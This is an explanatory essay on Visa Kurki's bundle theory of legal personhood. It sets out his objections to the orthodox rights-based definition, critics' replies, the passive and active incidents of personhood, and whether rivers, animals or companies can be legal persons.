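# Visa Kurki's bundle theory of legal personhood

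## Legal persons as holders of rights: the standard view and Kurki's objections

A legal person is an entity that a legal system treats as a person, whatever it may be outside the law. Western legal systems largely agree that every living human being is a legal person from birth (a "natural person"), that limited companies and states are too ("artificial persons"), and that furniture and livestock are not. In recent years activists, legislators and scholars have argued over whether animals, rivers and AI systems could or should be legal persons, and the status of foetuses remains in dispute, mainly because of abortion. These arguments raise the more basic question of what separates a legal person from everything else the law deals with.

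Visa Kurki, a Finnish legal philosopher and associate professor of jurisprudence at the University of Helsinki, rejects the long-standing view among lawyers that a legal person is whatever holds, or can hold, legal rights or duties. He calls this the Orthodox View, and argued against it at length in *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019) and more briefly in *Legal Personhood* (2023). He proposed replacing it with the Bundle Theory, which says that a legal person must hold enough of a particular set of legal positions. His main objection to the Orthodox View is that it conflicts with modern accounts of what a right is.

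### Rights and duties

Lawyers use the word "right" loosely. The American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld separated its senses in 1913, and English-language theorists of rights typically start from his analysis. If Jane can see into her neighbour's garden from her house, she has a right to look, in the sense that nothing forbids it, but the neighbour may block the view with a tall fence. Theorists today call this kind of permission a liberty. A claim-right is stronger, and consists in a duty that someone else owes the holder. Most theorists regard claim-rights as the central kind.

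Suppose Maria owes Ali money. Ali has a claim-right to repayment, and there are two main accounts of why. According to the will theory, he has it because he controls Maria's duty, in that he can demand the money or waive the debt. According to the interest theory, he has it because her duty serves his interests. In Kurki's 2019 book, as quoted by Folková (2024) in *Beyond Dualism(s)*, the test is whether performing the duty "typically" serves the holder's interests. So Ali would keep his right even if he were certain to gamble the money away.

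The choice between the interest theory and the will theory matters a great deal for beings that have interests but cannot make legal choices, though it makes no difference for a debt between two adults. A law against beating dogs puts a duty on people, and dogs are better off when people fulfill it, so dogs have a right under the interest theory. Many will theorists would say that dogs have no such right, because a dog can neither insist on the duty nor waive it.

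### The Orthodox View

The Orthodox View covers several definitions. The most permissive counts any holder of at least one legal right or legal duty as a legal person. A stricter version requires both. A New York court relied on this version in 2014 when it refused to extend legal rights to a chimpanzee, reasoning that chimpanzees cannot bear duties. The stricter version also excludes babies, who cannot bear duties either, and Kurki calls this conclusion unpalatable.

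In civil-law countries, whose private law descends from the Roman tradition, a legal person is usually defined as an entity with the capacity to hold rights. Capacity here means a status conferred by the legal system, not a natural ability, and an entity without it can have no rights at all. Folková gives the Czech Civil Code as an example. Its Article 15 defines legal personhood as the capacity to have rights and obligations, and under Article 17 only persons can have them. Kurki's 2019 book also lists a variant based on the capacity to take part in legal relations. The jurist Hans Kelsen went furthest and identified the person with the rights and duties themselves. In his view, biology studies the human being, while the person is only the set of rights and duties that jurists attribute to that human being.

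The Orthodox View has several strengths, many of which Kurki acknowledges. It can be explained in a sentence. It also draws a fairly clear line, since one need only find out whether an entity has any rights or duties (or the capacity for them). And it fits the vocabulary of civil-law countries, where the standard synonyms for "legal person", such as the German *Rechtssubjekt* and the French *sujet de droit*, can also mean "subject of rights". In those languages, saying that something has rights but is not a legal person sounds close to a contradiction. Kurki avoids this problem by using "legal subject" for any entity with rights or duties in a legal system and reserving "legal person" for entities that meet a more demanding standard, so the Orthodox View still works as an account of legal subjects.

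The view is also old, though not as old as many lawyers suppose. They often trace the division between persons and things to the Roman jurist Gaius. His textbook, the *Institutes* (about 160 AD), dealt with persons, things and actions in turn. Kurki, in *Animals, Slaves, and Corporations* (2017), argues that this order was probably just a practical way of arranging the rules. Gaius discussed slaves under both persons and things, and never wrote that they were not persons. His law of persons was about status, meaning whether someone was Roman or foreign, free or a slave, the head of a family or under the power of one.

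The strict division came some fourteen centuries later. The French law professor Hugues Doneau (1527–91) gave *persona* the technical sense of an individual with a certain standing as regards liberty, citizenship and family. The German jurist Hermann Vultejus then distinguished human beings from persons, by which he meant human beings with civil standing. Kurki thinks he was the first to claim that slaves were not persons. In the seventeenth century, Hugo Grotius wrote of persons, to whom rights belong, and things, over which rights extend. Leibniz treated persons as the subjects of rights and things as their objects, though even in his system one could leave a bridle to a horse. Kant and Hegel made the division central to their moral and legal philosophies, and John Austin, who had studied in Bonn, brought it into English legal thought. The Orthodox View could be modern and still be correct,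 but rejecting it does not mean rejecting two thousand years of settled law.

### The discrepancy problem

Kurki's main argument is that three things most jurists would like to accept cannot all be true: the Orthodox definition, a modern theory of rights, and a few settled beliefs about who is and is not a legal person, which Kurki calls "extensional beliefs".

Most jurisdictions forbid people to inflict unnecessary suffering on animals. Under the interest theory, that prohibition gives animals a claim-right, and on the permissive version of the Orthodox View, anything with a claim-right is a legal person. Yet hardly any lawyer believes that a cow is a legal person. Kurki concedes that the right is weak. Using the legal scholar Saskia Stucki's distinction between "simple" and "fundamental" rights, he accepts that animal welfare laws yield only simple ones. But the Orthodox definition sets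 no minimum strength, so even a weak right is enough for legal personhood.

Writers usually cite slaves in the antebellum United States as the clearest example of human beings who were not legal persons. Slaves could not make enforceable contracts, and other people owned them. But the criminal law gave them some protection, much as welfare laws protect animals now, and that is enough for rights under the interest theory. They could also appeal against criminal convictions, which Kurki counts as a right under the will theory. Naffine observes in *Who are Law's Persons?* (2003) that American law was inconsistent because it denied slaves many of the rights of persons while holding them responsible for their offences. A slave with a right of appeal and a duty to obey the criminal law meets even the strict definition that the New York court relied on.

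Infants pose the opposite problem. A newborn cannot demand or waive anything, so under the will theory it has no rights. It has no duties either, so on the Orthodox View it is not a legal person, although lawyers regard newborns as obvious examples. Kurki's earlier chapter, *Why Things Can Hold Rights* (2017), compares infants with foetuses, which under the interest theory already hold rights against certain forms of abortion, though most jurists do not count them as natural persons.

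| | Legal persons, by settled belief? | Rights under the interest theory? | Rights under the will theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | No | Yes | No, according to many will theorists |
| Antebellum slaves | No | Yes | Some, such as the right to appeal |
| Foetuses | No | Yes | No |
| Infants | Yes | Yes | No |

If having rights were the same as being a legal person, one of the two right-hand columns should match the column of settled beliefs, but neither does.

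Other versions of the Orthodox View do little to solve the problem. Requiring legal persons to hold duties as well as rights excludes animals, but it also excludes infants. Defining legal persons by their capacity to hold rights still includes animals that already hold rights, since they evidently have that capacity.

One could instead reject one of the other two members of the set. One could deny that welfare laws give animals rights, as many continental European lawyers would, but then one has to give up the interest theory or keep the word "right" for something weightier. Or one could give up some of the settled beliefs. Aalto-Heinilä and Karhu (2021), in *Animals, slaves, and beyond*, examine Kurki's choice of those beliefs and the part that values play in it. There is reason to be wary of the beliefs. "Slaves were not legal persons" is a judgement, and on Kurki's own evidence it is only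 roughly true, because slaves were legal persons for the purposes of criminal liability.

Kurki can use this to support his other complaint, that the Orthodox View accounts poorly for grey areas and gradual change. Under the common law doctrine of coverture, much of a married woman's legal status was absorbed into her husband's, but she kept some rights. On the permissive definition, she was therefore a legal person both before and after the reforms, so the definition does not capture women's long progress towards full legal personhood.

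The capacity version faces a separate objection. The idea of a capacity for rights comes from private law, where people acquire rights and duties through transactions and through wrongs done to one another. It is useful there, but elsewhere it often serves no purpose. A legislature that wants to protect someone from murder can make killing them a crime without first declaring that they "can hold rights within criminal law". Kurki then imagines Solveig, who can own property and enter contracts, but whom anyone may hit or kill without legal consequences. She has the capacity for rights, and very likely some actual rights. Kurki thinks it would be "at least somewhat strange" to call her a legal person, and concludes that personhood must consist partly in actually holding certain protections.

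"Somewhat" seems about right. A company has no body to protect, and nobody hesitates to call it a legal person, so the oddity must have something to do with the fact that people can hurt Solveig. The example does show that the capacity to own and to contract can exist without any protection, and few people would call someone in that position a legal person without qualification.

### Fasel's reply: fundamental rights

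The legal scholar Raffael Fasel reviews Kurki's 2019 book from the standpoint of animal rights law in *Shaving Ockham* (2021). He thinks Kurki has refuted a view that some of Kurki's main opponents never held. The title refers to Ockham's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simpler explanation. Kurki had admitted that his theory was much more complicated than the Orthodox View, but had answered that simplicity counts only when other things are equal. Fasel argues that a simpler theory works equally well.

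Fasel starts with two American animal rights lawyers whom Kurki places in the orthodox camp, Gary Francione and Steven Wise, the founder of the Nonhuman Rights Project. On Kurki's reading, Wise claims that animals, as legal things, hold no rights. But Fasel finds a passage in which Wise wrote that criminal statutes in some jurisdictions had already created claim-rights for animals. Wise wanted animals to have "dignity rights", fundamental rights such as bodily liberty and bodily integrity. Francione likewise accepted that a simple application of Hohfeld's scheme would give animals "all sorts of rights", but he denied that these were rights in the proper sense. He held that a proper right is a barrier that stops others from sacrificing the holder's interests for their own benefit.

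Fasel concedes that both men wrote ambiguously. Wise also argued that Hohfeld's legal relations can hold only between persons, and Kurki relies on this passage. The charge of misreading seems sound for Francione and arguable for Wise. Kurki's criticism still applies to the Czech Civil Code and the New York judgment, though, because both define persons by rights and duties in general, not just fundamental ones.

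In the review, Fasel draws the Fundamental Rights View out of the work of Wise and Francione. On this view, a legal person is an entity that holds fundamental legal rights. Fasel defines these, roughly, as complex sets of legal protections that guard their holder's basic interests, do not easily give way to competing interests, and allow the holder or a representative to go to court. They resemble human rights, except that animals could have them too.

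Fasel then goes through the five settled beliefs in Kurki's book:

- Living, sentient human beings who have been born are legal persons, because they have human rights.
- Animals and foetuses are generally not, because they have at most thin rights.
- Slaves were not, because they lacked human rights.
- Adults of sound mind differ in their legal personhood from infants and people with severe mental disabilities, and Fasel sees no difficulty here, since nothing in the view requires all human beings to have identical rights.
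- Companies are legal persons, because in many jurisdictions they have certain fundamental rights, such as the right to property.

If Fasel's proposal works, it solves the discrepancy problem and keeps a one-line definition. Kurki had already granted in the 2019 book that a thicker conception of rights fits the settled beliefs "much better". In the 2023 book, Kurki mentions Fasel's proposal as an attempt to meet the criticisms while keeping the simplicity of the Orthodox View, and does not argue against it there.

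The Fundamental Rights View can still be tested, and companies are a good place to begin. Kurki writes elsewhere in the 2023 book, "to generalise greatly", that companies in Europe are typically not subjects of fundamental rights law. He does not use the remark against Fasel, but it is awkward for her view because European companies are undoubtedly legal persons. Fasel can partly answer this, since EU law does grant companies some fundamental rights, including the right to conduct business. In *Whose Freedom is it Anyway?*, Gill-Pedro (2022) traces how that right developed in the case law.

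But companies do not seem to owe their personhood to such rights. If a state deleted every guarantee for companies from its constitution and left its company law alone, companies would still own buildings, sign contracts and sue their debtors, and lawyers would still call them legal persons. Fasel might reply that ordinary ownership, backed by the courts, already amounts to a fundamental right to property. That stretches the definition, which is about protecting the holder's basic interests. It is doubtful that a company has basic interests of its own, and Gill-Pedro treats protecting a company's freedom as instrumentally valuable, whereas protecting an individual's freedom is intrinsically valuable.

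Solveig's case is a problem here as well. If the right to property is enough to make a company a legal person, it should be enough for her, and she would again be a legal person whom anyone may kill. Fasel could require more fundamental rights for a human being than for a company. But then somebody has to work out how many rights each kind of entity needs, and which ones, and this brings back much of the complexity that Fasel hoped to remove.

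The Fundamental Rights View is also weak on responsibility. Fasel leaves the bearing of duties aside in a footnote, remarking that Kurki frequently does so too. Yet duties are a large part of what distinguishes an adult from an infant in law. Some of the difference is a matter of rights. The UN convention on disability, for instance, obliges states to recognise that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, which Kurki reads as the power to decide about one's own affairs. But an adult who burns down a neighbour's barn may go to prison and have to pay for the barn, and a two-year-old who does the same will not. Liability to punishment is not a right, fundamental or otherwise. The Fundamental Rights View agrees with the settled belief that antebellum slaves were not legal persons, but it does not account for the fact that courts tried them as responsible offenders.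 Fasel could account for this by allowing different kinds of legal personhood in different areas of law, an idea that the review sketches. Kurki instead counts legal responsibility as one of the "incidents", the positions that together make up legal personhood.

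## The passive and active incidents, and how personhood comes in degrees

Kurki modelled the Bundle Theory on an account of ownership. In 1961 the Oxford jurist Anthony Honoré analysed ownership as a collection of separate legal positions, or incidents, among them the right to possess a thing, the right to use it and the right to the income from it. An owner who lets a flat gives up possession to the tenant and still owns the flat. Legal personhood, on Kurki's view, works in much the same way. A legal person holds a large number of particular rights, duties and other positions, and may lack some of them without ceasing to be a person. Personhood is therefore a cluster property, meaning that it has several typical features, not all of which need be present, and no sharp boundary. (Other writers use "bundle theory" more loosely, for the idea that every kind of entity has its own particular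 set of rights and duties.)

Kurki lists nine incidents in the 2023 book. Only the active ones require the ability to act, so an infant can hold the passive ones.

| Group | Incident | Infant | Adult of sound mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive: substantive | Protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity | Yes | Yes |
| Passive: substantive | Capacity to benefit from special rights | Yes | Yes |
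| Passive: substantive | Capacity to own property | Yes | Yes |
| Passive: substantive | Not being ownable | Yes | Yes |
| Passive: remedy | Standing before courts and officials | Yes | Yes |
| Passive: remedy | Victim status in criminal law | Yes | Yes |
| Passive: remedy | Capacity to undergo legal harm | Yes | Yes |
| Active | Legal competences, such as making contracts without a representative | No | Yes |
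| Active | Onerous legal personhood: responsibility in criminal law, tort law and elsewhere | No | Yes |

### Mari and Solveig

Kurki explains the list by comparing an infant, Mari, with an adult, Solveig, who this time has the ordinary legal protections. The substantive incidents determine what other people and the state owe Mari. Nobody may kill her, injure her or lock her up. Folková reports that the 2019 book treats these protections as absolute, so nobody may weigh them against other interests. That seems too strong for liberty, since states quarantine people, but the protections are far stronger than anything animal welfare law offers.

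Mari can also own a house, cannot be owned herself, and can benefit from special rights. This is the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's term for rights that arise from a particular transaction or relationship, such as a contract. Hart at first thought that children could not hold them. Kurki replies, in Folková's account, that a guardian can exercise such rights for the child.

The remedy incidents determine what happens when someone violates these rights. Suppose a man injures Mari. Under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, the injury counts as a harm to her, and he may have to compensate her. Her representative can sue him in her name. If the injury is serious enough, she may also count as the victim of a crime under criminal law. Folková distinguishes two sides of standing. The courts must recognise the claim as enforceable, and somebody must be able to choose whether to enforce it. Mari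 has a claim that the courts recognise, and her representative chooses whether to enforce it.

Solveig has all of this, but unlike Mari, she can also manage her own rights, for example by signing a contract or deciding to sue, and can be held legally responsible for what she does. Kurki calls this responsibility onerous legal personhood. Managing rights and bearing responsibility both require some understanding of the legal world, since nobody can make a contract without some idea of what a contract is.

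The terms "passive" and "active" come from the Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick, author of *Institutions of Law* (2007). MacCormick had already divided legal personhood into four capacities, which Folková lists as pure passive capacity, passive transactional capacity, capacity responsibility and transactional capacity. The first two correspond roughly to Kurki's passive incidents, and the last two to onerous personhood and legal competences.

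### Who bears an infant's duties?

The claim that infants have no duties needs defending, because they can own property and be parties to contracts, and both usually bring duties. If an infant called Lauri inherits a house, somebody has to pay the property tax. Many common-law countries place a child's property in a trust, with the child as beneficiary. In many civil-law countries, Lauri would own the house directly but could enjoy it without being able to administer it. Lawyers there would probably say the tax was his duty. The German legal scholar Friederike Wapler simply asserts that children can have duties as well as rights.

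Kurki objects that nobody expects Lauri to do anything, and that his guardian, Maria, has to pay the tax. Kurki therefore distinguishes Lauri and Maria from the set of rights and duties held in Lauri's name, which he calls Lauri's legal platform. Maria administers the platform, Lauri benefits from it, and Maria owes Lauri a duty to run it for his good. If someone else becomes his guardian, the duty to pay the tax passes to the new guardian. Kurki suggests calling such duties "proxy duties", because "Lauri's duties" is shorthand for the duties of whoever represents him at the time.

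This is convincing about who has to act, but less so about who bears the burden, since Maria will normally pay the tax with Lauri's money. This matters because Kurki rejected the strict Orthodox definition partly on the ground that infants have no duties. The Lund legal scholar Hermansson (2023), in *Structuring Concepts of Legal Personhood*, argues that if representatives can carry duties on someone's behalf, Kurki's case against the Orthodox View depends on two rather marginal examples: the antebellum slave and the American pet trust, which lets an owner leave money for an animal's benefit. Hermansson still accepts Kurki's argument, but considers it weak.

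### Two senses of degree

Personhood comes in degrees because an entity can hold more or fewer of the incidents, and can hold a given incident more or less fully.

In the first sense, Solveig, with nine incidents, is more of a legal person than Mari, with seven. A cat with a pet trust is near the bottom of the scale. Kurki suggests that such a cat arguably owns property already, and so holds one significant incident. Banaś (2025), in *Ontology of Legal Personhood*, lists the main combinations of incidents that Kurki recognises. Mari's personhood is purely passive and Solveig's is independent. Older children have dependent personhood, which lies between the two. Purely onerous personhood is responsibility without protections, roughly the position of slaves under American criminal law.

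Kurki works out the second sense in most detail for legal competences. A competence is the capacity to change legal positions intentionally. Under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, even young children have a right to be heard, but the adults who decide need only give their views "due weight", so a right to be heard is not yet a competence. Kurki distinguishes three kinds of competence:

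- With a negative competence, a child can block a change that somebody else wants to make.
- With a dependent competence, a child can make a change, subject to somebody else's approval or veto.
- With an independent competence, the holder can make the change alone.

Finland's Freedom of Religion Act uses all three. Until a child is 12, the custodians decide whether the child belongs to a religious community. From 12, they need the child's written consent to enrol or withdraw the child. From 15, the child can also join or leave a community personally, with the custodians' written consent. At 18, the person decides alone. A 16-year-old therefore holds two competences over the same matter, the power to veto the custodians' plans and the power to act with their consent.

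Lawyers treat coming of age as a change in legal status, and the Bundle Theory can explain what that change consists of. The Finnish statute is also consistent with the Orthodox View, whose defenders could say that the teenager gains rights without becoming any more of a person.

Passive incidents can be partial too. In Western legal systems, an unborn child can inherit from a father who dies before the birth, but only if the child is born alive.

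How fully someone holds a competence need not depend on how well they can decide without help. The UN disability convention calls for supported decision-making to replace substituted decision-making, in which an appointed person decides according to the disabled person's best interests, even against that person's will. With supported decision-making, people who know the disabled person well help them decide, and the disabled person can refuse this help at any time. Someone who relies on such support still has an independent competence, because they don't need anyone else's consent.

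### Persons, things and outlaws

Kurki rejects the Orthodox View's claims that everything is either a person or a thing and that nothing is both. He understands a legal thing as something that people can own, and since ownership is itself a bundle, thinghood also comes in degrees. An entity can therefore be a person in some respects and a thing in others. The cat with the trust is its owner's property and arguably has property of its own. Fasel points out that others had seen this before Kurki. Francione wrote in 1995 that the law regarded slaves as both persons and property, and the political theorist Alasdair Cochrane observed in 2009 that companies are both.

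An entity can also be neither a legal person nor a thing. In medieval England and Sweden, outlawry banished people from society and stripped them of their rights, but it did not turn them into things, because nobody could own them. An outlaw therefore kept one incident on Kurki's list, not being ownable. But nobody can own the sun either, so this incident can hardly count for much on its own.

### How many incidents are enough?

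Kurki sets no minimum number of incidents for legal personhood. Folková asks about a minimum but finds no clear answer in the 2019 book, where Kurki says only that the incidents serve their purpose in society together.

Setting a minimum number of incidents for legal personhood would not help much. The 2023 table lists seven passive incidents, but Folková counts six because she treats owning property and not being ownable as one. A threshold of five, for example, would mean different things on the two lists, and it would give equal weight to incidents that differ greatly in importance.

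The vagueness of legal personhood mainly affects entities that fit none of the established legal categories. Kurki thinks that legal personhood is mostly a conclusion one reaches after working out an entity's legal situation. In everyday practice, lawyers mostly rely on narrower categories, such as natural person and limited company. Once they know that an entity belongs to one of these, they can infer that it can own property and go to court, subject to exceptions. These categories have fairly clear starting points, such as birth and registration.

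Hermansson would give personhood a necessary core with a bundle of typical features around it. The Orthodox View instead defines personhood by necessary and sufficient conditions, while the Bundle Theory requires only that an entity have enough of the typical features. Hermansson argues that the law itself makes certain positions necessary, including standing. The Swedish Foundations Act, for example, provides that a foundation can acquire rights, take on obligations and bring actions in court. If Hermansson is right, personhood is not a cluster property, contrary to the claim Kurki has described as the most original part of his theory.

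The objection works well for a category defined by statute, such as the Swedish foundation. It is less clear that all legal persons, in all the legal systems Kurki wants to cover, have shared a core. Under coverture, for example, an English wife generally could not sue without her husband. If standing belongs to the core, one has to say either that she was not a legal person, which ignores the rights she kept, or that she had limited standing, which means the core itself comes in degrees.

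### Tommy and the case for several kinds of personhood

Courts sometimes have to give a yes-or-no answer about an entity outside the established categories. In the New York case of 2014, the Nonhuman Rights Project petitioned for habeas corpus, the writ that protects personal freedom, on behalf of Tommy, the chimpanzee. Wise objected to the court's insistence on duties because many of the scholars it cited require only rights or duties, not both. The Bundle Theory suggests a further objection, that duties belong to active personhood, while habeas corpus protects liberty, a passive incident that Mari holds without having any duties.

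Even so, Kurki does not think a victory would have made Tommy a legal person without qualification. In a passage from his 2019 book that Fasel quotes, he writes that Tommy's status would have remained "markedly different" from that of human beings and companies. The ruling would have given Tommy a protected liberty and some means of enforcing it, but not the ability to own property or claim damages. Kurki would call him a legal person for the purposes of habeas corpus, or a subject of habeas corpus.

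The second label draws on Kurki's distinction between legal persons and legal subjects. An entity can be a subject of one area of law but not another. Mari is a passive subject of contract law, because others can make contracts in her name. Solveig is both a passive and an active subject, and animals are generally neither. Kurki finds that Finnish criminal law protects the interests of four kinds of entity: human beings, artificial persons, foetuses and animals. All four are subjects of criminal law, but only the first two are legal persons. He also counts being a defendant as passive, because a Finnish court can convict someone who is of unsound mind during the trial if they were of sound mind when they committed the crime.

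Fasel doubts that the distinction is necessary. If we can call Tommy a person for the purposes of habeas corpus, we could equally say that there are several kinds of legal personhood, which resemble one another without sharing an essential feature. Some courts already speak this way. In 2013 an Oregon court found that a horse was a "person" under a doctrine that lets police enter property to protect persons from harm. In 2020 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court considered whether a citizens' initiative for primate rights conflicted with the Civil Code's definition of a person. It found that the definition does not apply throughout Swiss law, and suggested that public law uses a different notion of personhood. Fasel adds that Kurki's distinction would require civil lawyers, who treat the two terms as synonyms, to change their habits.

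Kurki considered treating each incident separately but, Fasel reports, rejected the idea because the incidents are functionally connected in Western legal systems. Owners, for example, need standing to defend their property in court, and the law has to recognise damage to that property as a harm to the owner. Kurki notes that even a pet trust may involve limited forms of both incidents. Fasel replies that this leaves open what legal personhood is for, and that the answer will depend on which cases one counts as personhood to begin with. Banaś raises a similar doubt. Legal systems might grant personhood to make trade easier, to protect someone or to express an attitude towards an entity, so a single name may cover several institutions. In his view, the literature has largely not addressed this question.

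The connection is looser outside private law. Criminal responsibility, for instance, does not depend on being able to own anything. But Fasel's alternative resembles the Bundle Theory, because a cluster property does not need a feature that all its instances share. The remaining disagreement is about whether the incidents occur together often enough to deserve a common explanation, and in the central cases they do. A newborn acquires all the passive incidents at once, across contract, tort and criminal law, and a new company acquires most of the nine on registration. If these were separate kinds of personhood, one would still have to explain why the same entities keep acquiring them together. Fasel's proposal is more attractive for an entity like Tommy, who would have gained only one or two incidents and whose legal position would have been the same under either description.

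## Which entities can be legal persons

In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person. Courts and legislatures elsewhere have made similar decisions about the Atrato River in Colombia, the rivers of Bangladesh and the Mar Menor lagoon in Spain (Banaś). Other lawmakers have enacted what Liebman (2026) calls "nonpersonhood statutes", which deny personhood to entities such as animals, ecosystems and AI systems. Lawmakers on both sides assume that they can decide which entities are legal persons. Kurki thinks this power is limited, because some entities, including rivers, cannot be legal persons whatever a parliament enacts.

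### The case against limits

Kurki calls the opposing position the Anything-Goes View. In *Can Nature Hold Rights?* (2022), he identifies two main arguments for it. One is deference to legal authorities. Law creates its own statuses, so it seems natural that lawmakers can also decide who has them. David Gunkel and Jordan Wales wrote in 2021 that AI systems can "unequivocally" be legal persons, regardless of what an AI system is, as long as a head of state, legislature or court decides that they are. The legal philosopher Michael Hartney had put the point more broadly in 1991: "Whatever legal authorities say is a legal right, is a legal right." On Hartney's view, if a statute gives rights to trees, trees have legal rights, whatever philosophers conclude about their moral rights.

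The other argument is that companies can own buildings and sue people even though nobody can see or touch a company, so it is hard to see why a river could not. Prospect's *The weekly constitutional* remarks that animals, unlike companies, actually exist. American admiralty law treated ships as persons, which let people sue a ship directly when its owner lived across the Atlantic. In a 2017 ruling that has since been overturned, the High Court of Uttarakhand in India reasoned that courts may recognise even inanimate objects as juristic persons to serve "the needs and faith of the society".

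In *Earth, Wind, and Fire, and other dilemmas* (2021), the Finnish legal scholar Raimo Siltala applies the same thinking to sacred objects. A priest can express the alleged will of an idol or a holy book, which cannot speak for itself. Similarly, Siltala sees no inherent objection to appointing a legal spokesman for a sacred river or rock.

### Valid statutes and what they achieve

Kurki's first counterexample to the claim that anything can be a legal person is a sip of coffee he took at 5.35 pm on 26 June 2022, while writing the 2023 book. He asks whether a legislature could make that sip a legal person, and finds it hard to understand what such a law would mean. The example suggests that the claim is too strong, but it doesn't settle whether rivers can be legal persons.

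A defender of the Anything-Goes View could say that such a law would be pointless but possible, since Parliament could appoint a guardian to hold money in the sip's name. Kurki would accept that the statute was valid but deny that it had made the sip a legal person. He distinguishes the task of judges, who work out which rights and duties follow from a statute, from that of theorists, who explain what kind of arrangement those rights and duties amount to.

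To illustrate the difference, Kurki imagines a corrupt elite that sets up a legal person called the Great Spaghetti Monster, declares it a god deserving of public money, and appoints itself to speak for it. A judge may have to reason as if the monster existed to work out what its representatives may do, but a theorist can describe the arrangement as a scheme for enriching the elite.

Kelsen discussed a provision of the German Commercial Code under which a buyer who fails to return goods in time is treated in law as having accepted them. Nobody has to believe that the buyer really did. Kurki likewise understands the personhood of ships as a shorthand for applying certain rules to them. He adds that some buyers really do accept their goods, and similarly, the fact that some legal persons are fictions doesn't mean that all are.

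This is a good answer to Hartney. A parliament cannot settle by decree whether ownership is best understood as a bundle of rights or as control over an object, and scholars may likewise dispute what it has done when it declares a river a legal person. But the comparison with the German buyer is limited, because people accept goods outside the law as well as within it, so a legal rule about acceptance can depart from the facts. Legal personhood exists only within law. When an authority lists a historic house as a protected building, the house is legally protected, and nobody calls that a fiction. Kurki therefore has to show that legal personhood, unlike protected status, requires something of the entity that has it.

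### What a legal person must be able to hold

His argument for this goes roughly as follows:

1. Legal personhood consists of incidents, and the incidents are built from claim-rights, duties and competences.
2. An entity that can hold none of these therefore cannot be a legal person.
3. Holding duties and competences takes agency, meaning beliefs, desires and intentions, including some about rights and duties.
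4. Only something that others can wrong can hold claim-rights.
5. Others can wrong only sentient beings, and certain groups made up of them.
6. A river is neither an agent nor sentient, so it cannot be a legal person.

The third step is the least controversial. If a river floods a farm, it makes no sense to ask whether the river intended the damage or could have foreseen it. The jurist Richard Tur imagined a contract promising a river goats if it rose. Kurki asks how anyone would apply the usual rules of contract to such an agreement, such as the rule that excuses a party who can't perform because of unforeseeable events. He responds similarly to terra0, an art project whose creators imagined a forest that sells logging licences through automated contracts and eventually buys itself. Kurki argues that if anyone is acting there, it is the algorithm or its programmers.

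Infants also lack this kind of agency, but they are legal persons because they hold claim-rights. So the case against rivers being legal persons depends on the fourth and fifth steps. Kurki accepts the interest theory of claim-rights, but theorists disagree about what has interests. Matthew Kramer, who supervised Kurki's doctorate, attributes interests to anything whose condition can get better or worse, including paintings and buildings. The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor holds that every organism has a good of its own because it is organised to keep itself alive. One objection is that flames and hurricanes also maintain themselves.

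Interest theorists such as Kramer and Joseph Raz therefore add a further condition, that the holder must have ultimate value. Raz distinguished three kinds of value. A computer has instrumental value because of what people can do with it. A work of art can have intrinsic value because it is worth having apart from its effects, but it is still valuable to someone. A being has ultimate value if it matters for its own sake, rather than because it is valuable to someone else. In Raz's example, a man's relationship with his dog is intrinsically valuable because the man's well-being matters. Kurki thinks that the dog's well-being matters in the same way, and that only sentient beings have ultimate value.

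Kurki connects this to who can be wronged. A guardian who squanders an infant's money wrongs the infant, but someone who promises to water a neighbour's plant and lets it die wrongs the neighbour, not the plant. He explains the difference with an idea from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Petrol is good for a car and sunshine is good for a plant because they help the car and the plant to function, but an animal also experiences its own condition as good or bad. On Kurki's view, nature may still have intrinsic value, but it has that value for sentient beings.

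The sentience requirement has an awkward result for some human beings. Permanently comatose people and anencephalic infants, who are born without much of the brain, are not sentient, yet lawyers treat them as legal persons. Kurki calls such cases "exceedingly difficult" and mentions, as one possible conclusion, that these people cannot hold rights. This would not strictly contradict his settled beliefs, which cover only sentient human beings. But a permanently comatose patient still owns a house, and killing the patient is still a crime. It is hard to see why the patient's personhood is not also a fiction if the river's is.

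### Whether the limits rest on ethics

Kurki acknowledges that which entities can be legal persons depends partly on moral judgments. Raz and Kramer could agree about every fact of animal psychology and still disagree about whether animals can hold rights, because they disagree about whose lives matter for their own sake. Likewise, two people who both deny that plants have souls could disagree about whether anyone can wrong a plant. Kramer accepts this consequence and holds that cattle can hold legal rights in every jurisdiction and rock formations in none, whatever the officials there believe.

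Banaś objects to grounding legal personhood in this way. He uses the legal scholar Ngaire Naffine's distinction between Legalists, who think lawmakers can assign the status freely, and Realists, who tie it to features an entity has independently of law. Banaś classes Kurki as a moderate Realist, who must hold that some entities are necessarily excluded from the category. He also criticizes Kurki for not giving the exact condition for inclusion, beyond the ability to hold claim-rights and perform acts.

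Banaś (2021) argues in *Why cannot anything be a legal person?* that Kurki's theory ends up basing legal personhood on features that are not social. This should worry legal positivists, who hold that the content of the law depends on social facts such as enactments and judgments. Banaś would prefer pragmatic limits. On the related view that legal institutions are artifacts, a community can make any entity a legal person if doing so serves some purpose. This would presumably still exclude the sip of coffee, but it would include the river.

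A positivist can accept that legal outcomes depend partly on non-social facts. If a statute grants a pension to the oldest resident of a town, parliament makes the rule and people's ages determine who gets the money. Ethical premises are harder to accommodate. On Kurki's view, two scholars could agree on every Finnish statute and every fact about cows, and still disagree about whether Finnish law gives cows rights. A positivist could answer that they disagree only about how to describe the law, since they agree on what it requires people to do. That answer works, but it weakens the claim that rivers "cannot" be legal persons, because that claim would then also be only about how to describe the law.

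Siltala thinks Kurki leaves out the key question of what we need the concept of legal personhood for. He recommends looking at the specific rights and duties the law gives an entity, without asking whether it is a legal person. This approach suits a judge, who has to decide what someone may or must do. It is less helpful when people disagree about whose interests a representative should serve, because then it matters who the duties are owed to.

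### Mary and Mary Inc.

Companies are not sentient, but hardly anyone doubts that they are legal persons. Kurki explains their personhood with the idea of a legal platform, which he also uses for an infant's property. Suppose Mary opens a veterinary practice and sets up a one-person company, Mary Inc., to separate her business affairs from her private ones. She can now sign contracts as Mary or as Mary Inc. Kurki describes these as two legal masks, or platforms, used by the same woman.

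The rights and duties within a platform affect one another. If Mary Inc. goes bankrupt over one loan, its other creditors may lose money too. Platforms are separate from one another to varying degrees. The creditors of Mary Inc. cannot take Mary's private savings, but her private creditors can typically take Mary Inc., because she owns it. She can sell Mary Inc., but she keeps the platform she has had since birth.

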